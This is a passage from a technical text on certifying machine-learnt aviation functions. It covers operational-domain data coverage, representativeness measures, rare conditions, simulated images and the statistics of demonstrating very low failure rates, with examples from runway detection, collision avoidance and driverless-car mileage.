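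For certification, engineers would also have to explain any gap in coverage. Suppose no test image activates a certain neuron in the runway finder. The team can search for an image that does, but no requirement defines the neuron's purpose, so nobody can tell whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the neuron responds to something it should ignore. The team could delete the neuron, as it would delete an unexplained branch, without changing any test result, but the network might need that neuron to find a runway in snow.

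## Gaps in data coverage

Testers can interpret a gap in the operating conditions more easily than a gap in neuron coverage, which they can't interpret if nobody knows what the neuron is for. If the data has no images of wet runways at night, any pilot understands the problem and the team knows how to close the gap. European guidance therefore applies coverage to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the function is meant to work. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", without saying how to demonstrate that level.

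### Describing the operating conditions

ODDs come from the car industry, where they limit automated driving to certain places, weather and times of day. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which states how the parameters affect each other. For example, a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. Experts can often write down the ranges, but many of the relations are almost impossible to define in advance, for instance when they depend on the weather.

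For the runway finder, a team might choose ten parameters: time of day, visibility, precipitation, cloud, runway surface, markings, runway lights, terrain, distance and sideways offset. It could divide each into five values, such as dry, wet, flooded, snowy and icy for the runway surface. Because these parameters describe the scene rather than the pixels, someone has to attach ten values to every image, or a million values for 100,000 images. Flight records can supply the time and distance, but a person may have to judge the state of the markings.

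### Why fog needs two different shares of the data

Data are complete if every relevant condition in the ODD appears in them, and representative if conditions appear as often as they do in operation. For rare conditions, the two goals conflict. Suppose that fog appears in one approach image in 1,000, and that the runway finder is wrong on 0.5 per cent of clear images and 20 per cent of foggy ones. A team could build either of these test sets:

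| Test set | Clear images | Foggy images | Expected errors | Overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog at its real share | 9,990 | 10 | 52 | 0.52% |
| Fog over-sampled | 9,000 | 1,000 | 245 | 2.45% |

The first set gives a fair estimate of the error rate in service, but its ten foggy images are too few to show how badly the network performs in fog. The second set shows this weakness but greatly overstates the overall error rate.

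The team can use the second set for both purposes if it weights the error rate in each condition by how often that condition really occurs. With fog in 0.1 per cent of images, the overall error rate is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 20, which is 0.52 per cent again. But the method only works if the team knows the real share. If fog actually appears in 1 per cent of images, the error rate is 0.70 per cent. Weather records only approximate this share, because they give the hours of fog at an airport and some crews divert when fog closes in.

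### Counting combinations and pairs

Combinations of conditions matter because a network that copes with rain and with darkness may still fail on a rainy night. Ten parameters with five values each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. If only the distance changes during an approach, each approach covers five combinations, and the aircraft would need nearly two million approaches to cover them all, even with no repeats. Some combinations are impossible, such as heavy snowfall from a clear sky, but millions would remain.

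Testers of conventional software have the same problem and often settle for covering every pair of parameter values. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 value pairs. One image covers 45 of them, so at least 25 images are needed, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidance anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters.

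Suppose the runway finder fails when the surface is wet, the sun is low and the markings are worn. A pairwise test set might contain a wet runway in low sun with fresh markings, a wet runway with worn markings under cloud, and a dry runway with worn markings in low sun. The runway finder could pass on all three images and still fail when the three conditions occur together. Each image covers 120 of the 15,000 possible combinations of three values, so 50 images can cover at most 6,000.

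Experience supports pairwise testing for conventional programs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that one or two conditions triggered most of the failures they examined, and that none needed more than six. This is plausible because a branch in a program usually depends on only a few conditions. A neural network mixes all its inputs, and nobody has shown that its failures also depend on so few conditions. Even if they did, testing every combination of six parameters would mean covering 3,281,250 value combinations.

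Lanus, Kuhn and colleagues have adapted these counts to data sets. For combinations of t parameters, the coverage of a data set D is

coverage = (number of t-way value combinations that appear in D) / (number of possible t-way value combinations)

A second measure compares two data sets, A and B:

difference = (number of combinations in B that are missing from A) / (number of combinations in B)

Suppose the training images from 20 airports contain 1,050 of the 1,125 value pairs, so their pairwise coverage is 93 per cent. Images from a new airport contain 400 value pairs, 60 of which never appear in training, so the difference is 15 per cent. The team can list the 60 pairs and collect images of them before extending the function to that airport. The measure depends on the direction of the comparison. Most of the training pairs may be absent at the new airport, but this matters much less, because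 the network has only been trained on more pairs than it needs there.

Both measures record only whether a combination appears, so one image of a wet runway at night counts as much as a thousand. Yet a network can be right on one video frame and wrong on the next.

### The MLEAP project

EASA managed a two-year research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to find practical ways of meeting its guidance. Airbus Protect, the French national metrology and testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out with European Union funding. According to EASA's 2024 announcement of the results, *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency has used the first findings in its guidance and will use the rest when it writes rules. The conclusions are the consortium's own and do not bind EASA.

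In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative, including the required performance, the number of dimensions in the data and how people sample and label them. They reviewed more than 80 publications and tools and chose methods to test. They tried the methods first on small data sets, then on larger ones that they knew well, so that they could judge the answers. They then applied the methods to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

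Some of the methods that the team reviewed measure diversity. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the full project report, describes one based on Shannon entropy. If a share pᵢ of the images has value i of some parameter, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A set with equal numbers of day and night images has an entropy of 1 bit, and a set with 99 per cent day images has 0.08 bits. The calculation requires a label for each condition. The images may not have these labels, and adding them takes time and money. The measure also favours equal shares, so a set that matches real operation, with few night landings, gets a low score.

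Another method needs no such labels. It treats each image as a vector and computes the squared volume of the slanted box that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, this score is sin²θ, which falls from 1 at right angles to 0.0003 at one degree. Consecutive frames from the runway finder's camera look almost the same, so a pair of them would score close to 0. But irrelevant variety, such as different cloud shapes above the same runway, can also raise the score.

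The methods gave useful information about tables of numbers and about images, but not about numerical representations of speech. The team dismissed few of them outright, but none could isolate the effect of any of the factors, because most were designed for other purposes. Galibert and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough and that experts still have to analyse the results rigorously. An applicant can therefore use these tools to find weak spots in the data, but not to certify that the data are complete.

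The project recommends using the ODD to decide what data to collect before training, then using the trained model's errors to find where the data fall short. The team also tested two remedies for unbalanced data on the collision-avoidance task, but neither clearly improved how well the network generalised.

### Completeness in a collision-avoidance system

In the first of their two studies, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center quantified completeness. They used VerticalCAS, a version of the climbing and descending system described earlier. Engineers call the other aircraft the intruder. The team divided the range of each input into intervals, or bins.

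| Input | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 possible values | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 55,296,000 combinations. The team reduced it to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and by assuming that the intruder flies level, as it did in all the team's simulations. It then removed combinations that it considered irrelevant. One rule excludes an intruder too far above or below to become a danger in the time left. The largest relative altitude that still matters, τ seconds before the closest approach, is

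h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

because the aircraft can climb or descend at up to 53.3 feet per second and the team counts a separation of 100 feet as a near collision. Ten seconds before the closest approach, the limit is 633 feet. A second rule excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. These rules left 76,416 combinations.

The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which had not been designed to achieve coverage. The rows covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 per cent. Before the two rules were applied, they covered 6,455 of 192,000, or 3.36 per cent, an average of about 300 rows for each combination covered. The team's program lists the missing combinations so that engineers can simulate them, which is feasible for a function with so few inputs.

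Stefani and colleagues state that their rules discard no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which follows from the aircraft's performance, but less so for the second rule. An aircraft that is above the intruder and climbing is moving away from it, but the network could still wrongly advise the pilot to descend. The biggest reduction, by a factor of 288, came from simplifying two inputs rather than from physics. Full coverage of the remaining grid would provide no evidence about an intruder that climbs or descends.

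A single data point covers a bin, but the network may still give the wrong advice there. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Their method also applies only to parameters that can be put in order, such as altitude or brightness. Several of the runway finder's parameters, including terrain, have no natural order and would need separate treatment.

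### Representativeness and its reference

To measure representativeness, a team needs a target distribution P, the shares it expects in operation, to compare with the distribution Q in its data. The second study uses two measures for this. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over the bins, and D is zero if the two distributions match. The second is Cramér's V, which for this comparison is

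V = √(χ² / n), where χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum uses the number of data points in each bin, and n is the total.

EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test, which rejects the data if χ² exceeds a limit. The team found the test useless for large data sets because χ² grows with the number of rows, n. Suppose half of all encounters in the target occur by day, compared with 50.1 per cent in the data. With 1,000 rows, χ² is 0.004, and the data pass at the usual limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million rows, χ² is 7.9, and the data fail even though the difference has no practical importance. V is 0.002 in both cases.

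The study used simulated data for VerticalCAS and for the turning system. Four of the results show how the measures can disagree:

| Parameter | Bins with data | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| Relative altitude (vertical system) | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical rate (vertical system) | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
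| Relative heading (turning system) | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

The ratings are the team's own guide values, not EASA limits. The relative altitudes filled almost 90 per cent of the bins but lay mostly within 500 feet of zero, while the target spread them over 2,800 feet in both directions. The data were thus nearly complete for this parameter but not representative.

The data may not have been at fault, however. Stefani and colleagues had no records of real encounters, so they chose the target distributions by expert judgement. They concede that realistic encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes, so the simulated data may be closer to reality than the target. A mismatch can mean that either the data or the target is wrong, and only records of real encounters could show which.

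The study also checks each parameter separately, so data for the runway finder could pass with the right shares of fog and darkness but no fog at night. In the completeness study, data of the same kind filled only about 3 per cent of the combinations of bins, although such data had filled most of the bins for each parameter alone. The comparison is rough because the completeness study used different ranges and bins.

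### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

If experts cannot write down the whole ODD, engineers could try to derive it from recorded flights. Christensen, Köster and colleagues treat each recorded situation as an anchor point. A new situation x has an affinity with anchor xᵢ that decreases with distance. For one parameter, with a width σᵢ computed from the spacing of the data, it is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

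The combined affinity is α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)), and x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. One anchor at a distance of σᵢ gives an affinity of 0.61, and two such anchors give 0.85. The result does not depend on the order of the data, so an assessor can reproduce it.

The team tested the method on the same two types of collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 anchor points for the vertical one and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Engineers had already defined the ODD for both, so the team could compare the derived region with the known one at a million sample points. More than 99 per cent of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the threshold chosen from the data, it accepted only 59 per cent of the points inside the vertical system's ODD and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of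 either ODD.

The method follows the data much more closely than a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. In one test, the team removed a region from the vertical system's ODD. The hull accepted 54.7 per cent of test points from that region, while the new method accepted 4.2 per cent. That fell to 0.55 per cent when the team supplied examples of forbidden points.

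A derived ODD describes where data are dense, which is not the same as where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that it includes unsafe conditions that occur in the recordings and excludes valid conditions that do not. A data set will also almost inevitably cover an ODD derived from it, so treating high coverage as evidence of completeness would be circular. If nobody recorded a landing in snow, the derived ODD will exclude snow, which is dangerous unless the manufacturer also prohibits using the function in snow. The team intends the method to support expert judgement, not replace it.

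### Conditions that nobody listed

A data set can cover all 1,125 value pairs and still leave out something important. If every airport in the collection has a service road to the left of the runway, as in the earlier example, checking the ten parameters won't reveal it, because none of them describes roads. Nor will the check reveal that the data lack a new type of runway light, or a solar farm that reflects the sun like wet asphalt.

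Adding parameters helps only with the conditions that people think of. An eleventh parameter with five values raises the number of value pairs only from 1,125 to 1,375, but it raises the number of full combinations to almost 49 million. Dividing parameters into values also hides assumptions. If "wet" includes both a damp runway and one that reflects the approach lights, a team may collect data only from damp runways and consider "wet" covered.

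Engineers can search for unlisted conditions by looking for images that a model fails to predict. EASA's project report describes a method for self-driving cars in which one network predicts the next video frame and another identifies the objects in the scene. The system flags a frame if it contains something unpredicted that belongs to a relevant class, such as moving objects, and is in a relevant place, which for a car would exclude an aircraft in the sky. A team could use a similar detector to pick out unusual landings for people to examine, and could then add a parameter to the ODD. But the detector can find only what the cameras have recorded, and it relies on learnt models that may miss the same things as the runway finder.

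### Rare events and heavy tails

Shortages of rare conditions barely affect the measures of representativeness, because these weight conditions by how common they are and not by how much harm they could do. Suppose fog makes up 1 per cent of approaches but only 0.1 per cent of the data. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.014 and Cramér's V is 0.09. Both values count as excellent on the scales of Stefani and colleagues, despite a tenfold shortage of a dangerous condition. The team recommends stricter limits for parameters that matter more for safety, but these would also have to apply to the rare values within a parameter.

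Aviation's limits on failure rates are so low that even very rare conditions matter. If the runway finder always misleads the crew in a condition that arises once in 100,000 hours of use, its failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the limit for a hazardous failure. A team that records 5,000 hours of approaches has about a 5 per cent chance of encountering that condition.

The benefit of collecting more data depends on how many kinds of rare conditions there are. Suppose rare conditions of any kind occur once in 1,000 hours in total. The table compares two possibilities, assuming that all kinds are equally common.

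| | 1,000 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each kind occurs once in | 1 million hours | 100 million hours |
| Share of kinds seen after 1 million hours | 63% | 1% |
| Rate of unusual conditions still unseen | about once in 2,700 hours | about once in 1,010 hours |

If there were 100,000 kinds of unusual conditions, a team could record a million hours, correct every weakness it found, and still meet new kinds almost as often as before. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very rare events make up a large share of the total. Nobody knows how heavy the tail is for views of runways, but a team can look for signs in its own records. If nearly every unusual landing in the latest month is of a new kind, the tail is probably heavy, and collecting more data will close the gap slowly. Statistical bounds on the error rate do not solve this problem, because they assume that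 the data represent the conditions met in operation.

### Simulated and synthetic images

Some data is too dangerous to collect in flight, such as images of a runway taken while flying an airliner through volcanic ash or landing towards a fuel truck. Collision-avoidance researchers rely on simulated encounters for the same reason. Simulation also lets engineers change one condition at a time and work through a list of combinations missing from the data.

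Simulated data contain only the variation programmed into them. In the collision-avoidance data, the aircraft's own speed in the turning system was always 865 feet per second, and the intruder's speed in the defined range varied by only 23 feet per second. In the vertical system, the intruder never climbed or descended. More simulated flights of this kind would add millions of rows but none of the missing conditions.

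For cameras, the images themselves may also be unrealistic. *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation* (Tsai, Hung and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. A network trained on about 25,000 images from a video game scored 36.6 out of 100 on real photographs for the overlap between predicted and correct regions. The same type of network scored 65.1 after training on about 3,000 real photographs. Adapting the game-trained network with unlabelled real photographs raised its score to 42.4.

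Later methods have done much better. *DAFormer* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2022) reached 68.3 on the same task with a newer type of network, again using labelled game images and unlabelled real ones. Simulated images can therefore be very useful in training, but such methods also need real images to adapt to, and a team has few or no photographs of conditions it cannot stage.

As a compromise, a team can alter real images, for example by using a program to add fog to a clear photograph of a runway, and count the results as foggy. In real fog, though, the approach lights have halos, the runway is often damp and the shadows disappear. If the program only makes the image paler, the network may just learn to handle pale images, and the coverage table will show fog as covered although the data contains no real foggy runway. Teams should at least report real, altered and simulated images separately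 for each condition.

Simulated images need more justification as test evidence than as training data, because an unrealistic test image can hide a failure, whereas an unrealistic training image may still help the network learn. One check is to recreate real landing approaches in the simulator and compare the network's errors. Suppose the network fails on 20 of 1,000 real images and on 20 of the 1,000 simulated copies. The error rates match, but if only three of the failures are on the same scenes, the simulator does not predict which scenes the network will fail on. Even if all 20 match, the check supports the simulator only for conditions in which the aircraft has flown. For conditions it has not flown in, such as volcanic ash or a truck on the runway, engineers would have to argue from the physics of light and the camera that the simulated images are close enough to real ones.

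## How much testing a failure rate would need

Premise 6 is that nobody needs to measure a failure rate, because work at level B rigour gives enough confidence. It relies on the other five premises, and a learnt function weakens all of them. A manufacturer could instead run the finished runway finder and count its failures.

Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program has a failure rate even if each input always gives a right result or always gives a wrong one, because its inputs arrive unpredictably.

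### Hours without a failure

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−rt). If a product with a rate of r or worse should have at most a small probability, a, of passing the test, then

e^(−rt) ≤ a, so t ≥ −ln(a) / r

The confidence level is 1 − a. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(a) is almost exactly 3, so the test must last three times the average time between failures that the limit allows.

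| Severity class | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy running non-stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The runway finder's limit is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour of use. Showing that it meets this limit would take 30 million hours of testing without a failure. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 90 million hours in 30 years. If each flight lasts two hours and uses the function for three minutes, the fleet will log 2.25 million hours of use in that time, about a thirteenth of what the test requires. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours. If the team then retrained the network to correct the failure, it would have a new function and would have to start counting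 again.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten such tests, including extrapolating from failure rates during debugging. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this trend to a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, for a program that processes ten inputs a second. To meet that requirement, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

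Another way is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that rarely receives an input. If it receives one an hour and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate for the same requirement falls from over a million years to about 32. The runway finder's team can also process stored images quickly, but it would first have to record 30 million hours of approaches and obtain the correct answers for the images.

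### What a clean record adds to prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with no opinion, which they represent by treating all rates as equally plausible, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

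t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 per cent.

An observer who trusts the development process can start with a stronger belief in the product's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong that belief must be for a product that passes a 1,000-hour test to have an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must give the product a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving a million hours before the test, so the test adds very little.

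Such a belief could come from earlier projects. If n projects using the same method have all succeeded, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this probability is 92 per cent. The calculation assumes that the projects are alike. A company building its first learnt function has no earlier projects to count.

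The argument also applies to conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini complained that aviation requires a very low failure probability but accepts evidence that cannot demonstrate it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they report that some people have since used their argument to defend this practice, on the grounds that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, it was right to certify without a demonstration. They disagree, and think people should openly treat the decision to deploy such a system as a judgement about acceptable risk.

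They also deny having set a fixed limit on what tests can show. Computers are now fast enough to simulate very long tests, but doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then limit the confidence those tests can justify. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The table supports this more qualified view, since 3,000 hours of testing for a minor failure is quite feasible.

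### What 271 million driverless miles show

Carmakers can do the same calculation in miles. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability, using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for comparison. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their result for 95 per cent confidence as 275 million miles without a death, a distance equal to 3 divided by the rate.

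Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes far more driving, 8.8 billion miles, because about 96 deaths are needed. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. One participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. But that many cars would presumably be in public use already, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could demonstrate before release.

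Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would have passed the smaller figure, 275 million, in July.

But those miles included at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, was hit by an oncoming car and died. The benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. If this was the only death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

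The mileage is already enough for injuries, which are much more common. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a gap too large for chance to explain. These are the company's own figures, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large difference. It found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

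The comparison is valid only for the conditions in which the cars drove. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that the comparison covers selected cities with almost no snow, leaves out motorways and does not match driving by time of day.

At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. If a given type of failure never occurred in that time, the record would support a rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. An aircraft function whose failure would be hazardous would need nearly three times as many hours, and one whose failure would be catastrophic about 280 times as many. The miles also date back to 2019, so they cover many versions of the software, but the calculation assumes a single product.

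### Conservative Bayesian inference

Counting only miles driven ignores everything else engineers know about a car. A participant in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, who had co-authored a paper on the problem, considers this unrealistic because nobody would develop such a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before the test driving begins. The participant prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

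An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few experts could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two limited beliefs from the expert and assumes the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops related reasoning for an expert who can state only a claim and a degree of confidence in it.

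A simple version shows how the method works. Suppose an expert believes with probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than g, a goal stricter than the limit r. A clean test counts least in favour of the product if the whole of θ lies exactly at g and the rest of the probability lies just above r. A good product is then as likely as possible to fail the test, and a bad one as likely as possible to pass. After t failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than r is at least

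θe^(−gt) / (θe^(−gt) + (1 − θ)e^(−rt))

With r = 10⁻⁷, g = 10⁻⁸ and θ = 0.9, the team reaches 95 per cent confidence after 8.3 million hours of testing instead of 30 million. With θ = 0.5 it needs 33 million hours, so this weaker prior belief saves no testing time. A more realistic test of 10,000 hours would raise the expert's confidence from 90 per cent to 90.01 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, the test conditions match those in operation, and the product does not change. It also assumes that the expert has good reasons for the 90 per cent figure. For conventional software, these reasons come from the development process, but that process provides much weaker evidence about a learnt function. The method is still useful for reviewing an argument, because an assessor can see the figure and ask for the evidence behind it.

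### From test images to an error rate

Development teams usually measure errors on a test set rather than failures per hour. If a network's true error rate is p, the probability that it makes no errors on n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to at most a gives

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p at 95 per cent confidence

To support a claim that the error rate is below 10⁻⁴, the team needs to test about 30,000 images without an error. If it tries 100 versions on the same images and keeps one that passes, it needs about 76,000, because each version has its own chance of passing by luck.

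Most networks make some errors. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the error rate measured on the test set, p̂, is likely to be from the true rate:

Pr(|p − p̂| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With a margin ε of 10⁻⁴ and 95 per cent confidence, n is about 184 million. The inequality requires so many images because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50 per cent, where results vary most. When errors are rare, an exact calculation needs far fewer images. Three errors in 78,000 images also support a rate below 10⁻⁴.

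### From errors per image to failures per hour

The same test score can correspond to very different failure rates. Delseny and colleagues consider a model that misses one obstacle in 1,000. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, but only 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour.

The runway finder's limit of one misleading output in 360 billion images allows an error rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per image, if errors are independent and each one misleads the crew. To support that rate, an error-free test would need 1.1 trillion independent images, the number the camera takes in 30 million hours. An error-free test on 30,000 images supports only a rate about 36 million times the allowed one.

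A sensible design would rely on more than one image. Suppose the function reports a position only when five images in a row agree. If errors are independent, a misleading report requires five errors in a row, which has probability p⁵, where p is the error rate per image. A rate just under 0.5 per cent then meets the limit, and the team could demonstrate that rate with about 600 error-free images.

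In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) applies this reasoning to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in two out of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai concludes that the network may miss the sign in up to 10 per cent of images, since the probability of seven or more misses is then 5 × 10⁻⁵. Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin of 0.012 and 99.9 per cent confidence, gives a test set of 26,393 independent images.

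But successive video images are not independent, as Pai stresses. Glare that hides a sign in one image probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 of that sign's images and detects the other signs every time. Its error rate per image is still 10 per cent, but the system misses a tenth of all signs, about 2,000 times as many as calculated. Pai therefore uses the calculation to set requirements for the network, and warns against using it to verify that the system meets them.

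A team can avoid the assumption by testing whole taxi operations. About 15,000 operations that pass a sign, with no missed warnings, would support the safety objective directly. A missed warning is classed as a minor failure because pilots are expected to see the signs themselves, which makes this amount of testing feasible.

Testing also cannot show that errors are independent enough for a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli explain why in the case of separately written programs that vote on each output. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, joint failures should occur at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far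 more often than independent programs would have.

Correlation also reduces how much a test set can show. If each approach contributes m images and the errors within an approach have a correlation of ρ, then n images are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 approaches of 1,800 images each and a correlation of 0.1, 1.8 million images are worth about 10,000. Recording more approaches helps much more than recording more images of each.

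Correlated errors allow a higher error rate per image. If errors come in runs of 300 images and each run misleads the crew once, the limit rises to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the team still has to show that such runs occur less than once in ten million hours, which takes 30 million hours of failure-free use.

### Bounds based on the training data

Generalisation bounds, the learning-theory results mentioned earlier, could in principle offer more than a test set, because they use only a model's training data to put an upper limit on its likely error on new data.

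The oldest bounds use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of functions is. It is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible assignment of two labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate three suitably placed points in every way, but no four points. In the form that Delseny and colleagues give, the margin is at most

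C₁√(VC/N) + C₂√(log(1/ε)/N)

Here N is the number of training examples, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and ε is the probability that the bound fails. For a network with a VC dimension of 100,000, they estimate that a margin of 10⁻⁵ requires about 10¹⁵ examples. With 100,000 examples, the first square root is 1, so if C₁ is at least 1, the bound is useless because it allows an error rate of 100 per cent.

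VC bounds are so loose because they hold for every function in the family, including ones that merely memorise the training images. PAC-Bayes bounds depend more on what training actually produced. Before training, the analyst chooses a probability distribution P over the possible weights. Afterwards, the analyst describes the result by another distribution, Q, concentrated around the trained weights. One common version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of networks drawn from Q exceeds their average training error by no more than

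√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far training has moved the weights from what the analyst expected. With 100,000 images, a divergence of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 16 percentage points, which is informative, unlike the VC bound. But even with zero divergence, the margin would be 0.7 percentage points, far above the error rate of a few in a trillion that the runway finder needs. The bound also applies to an average over many random networks, so the manufacturer would need a further argument to cover the one frozen network in the aircraft.

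Delseny and colleagues conclude that most established bounds are too large to explain why deep networks perform well in practice. Researchers are working on tighter ones that take account of the data or the network's structure. For a frozen network, a clean test set gives a much tighter result and requires far less theory.

### When test data and operation differ

All these bounds assume that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. If the distributions differ, for instance because the test images lack fog, adding more images of the same kind narrows the statistical margin but does not reveal the problem.

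Such a difference can easily arise, as Recht and colleagues showed in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only about 1.4 points, so chance could not explain the drops.

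One suspected cause was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over many years. But the models that did best on the old images generally also did best on the new ones, which suggested the new images were slightly harder.

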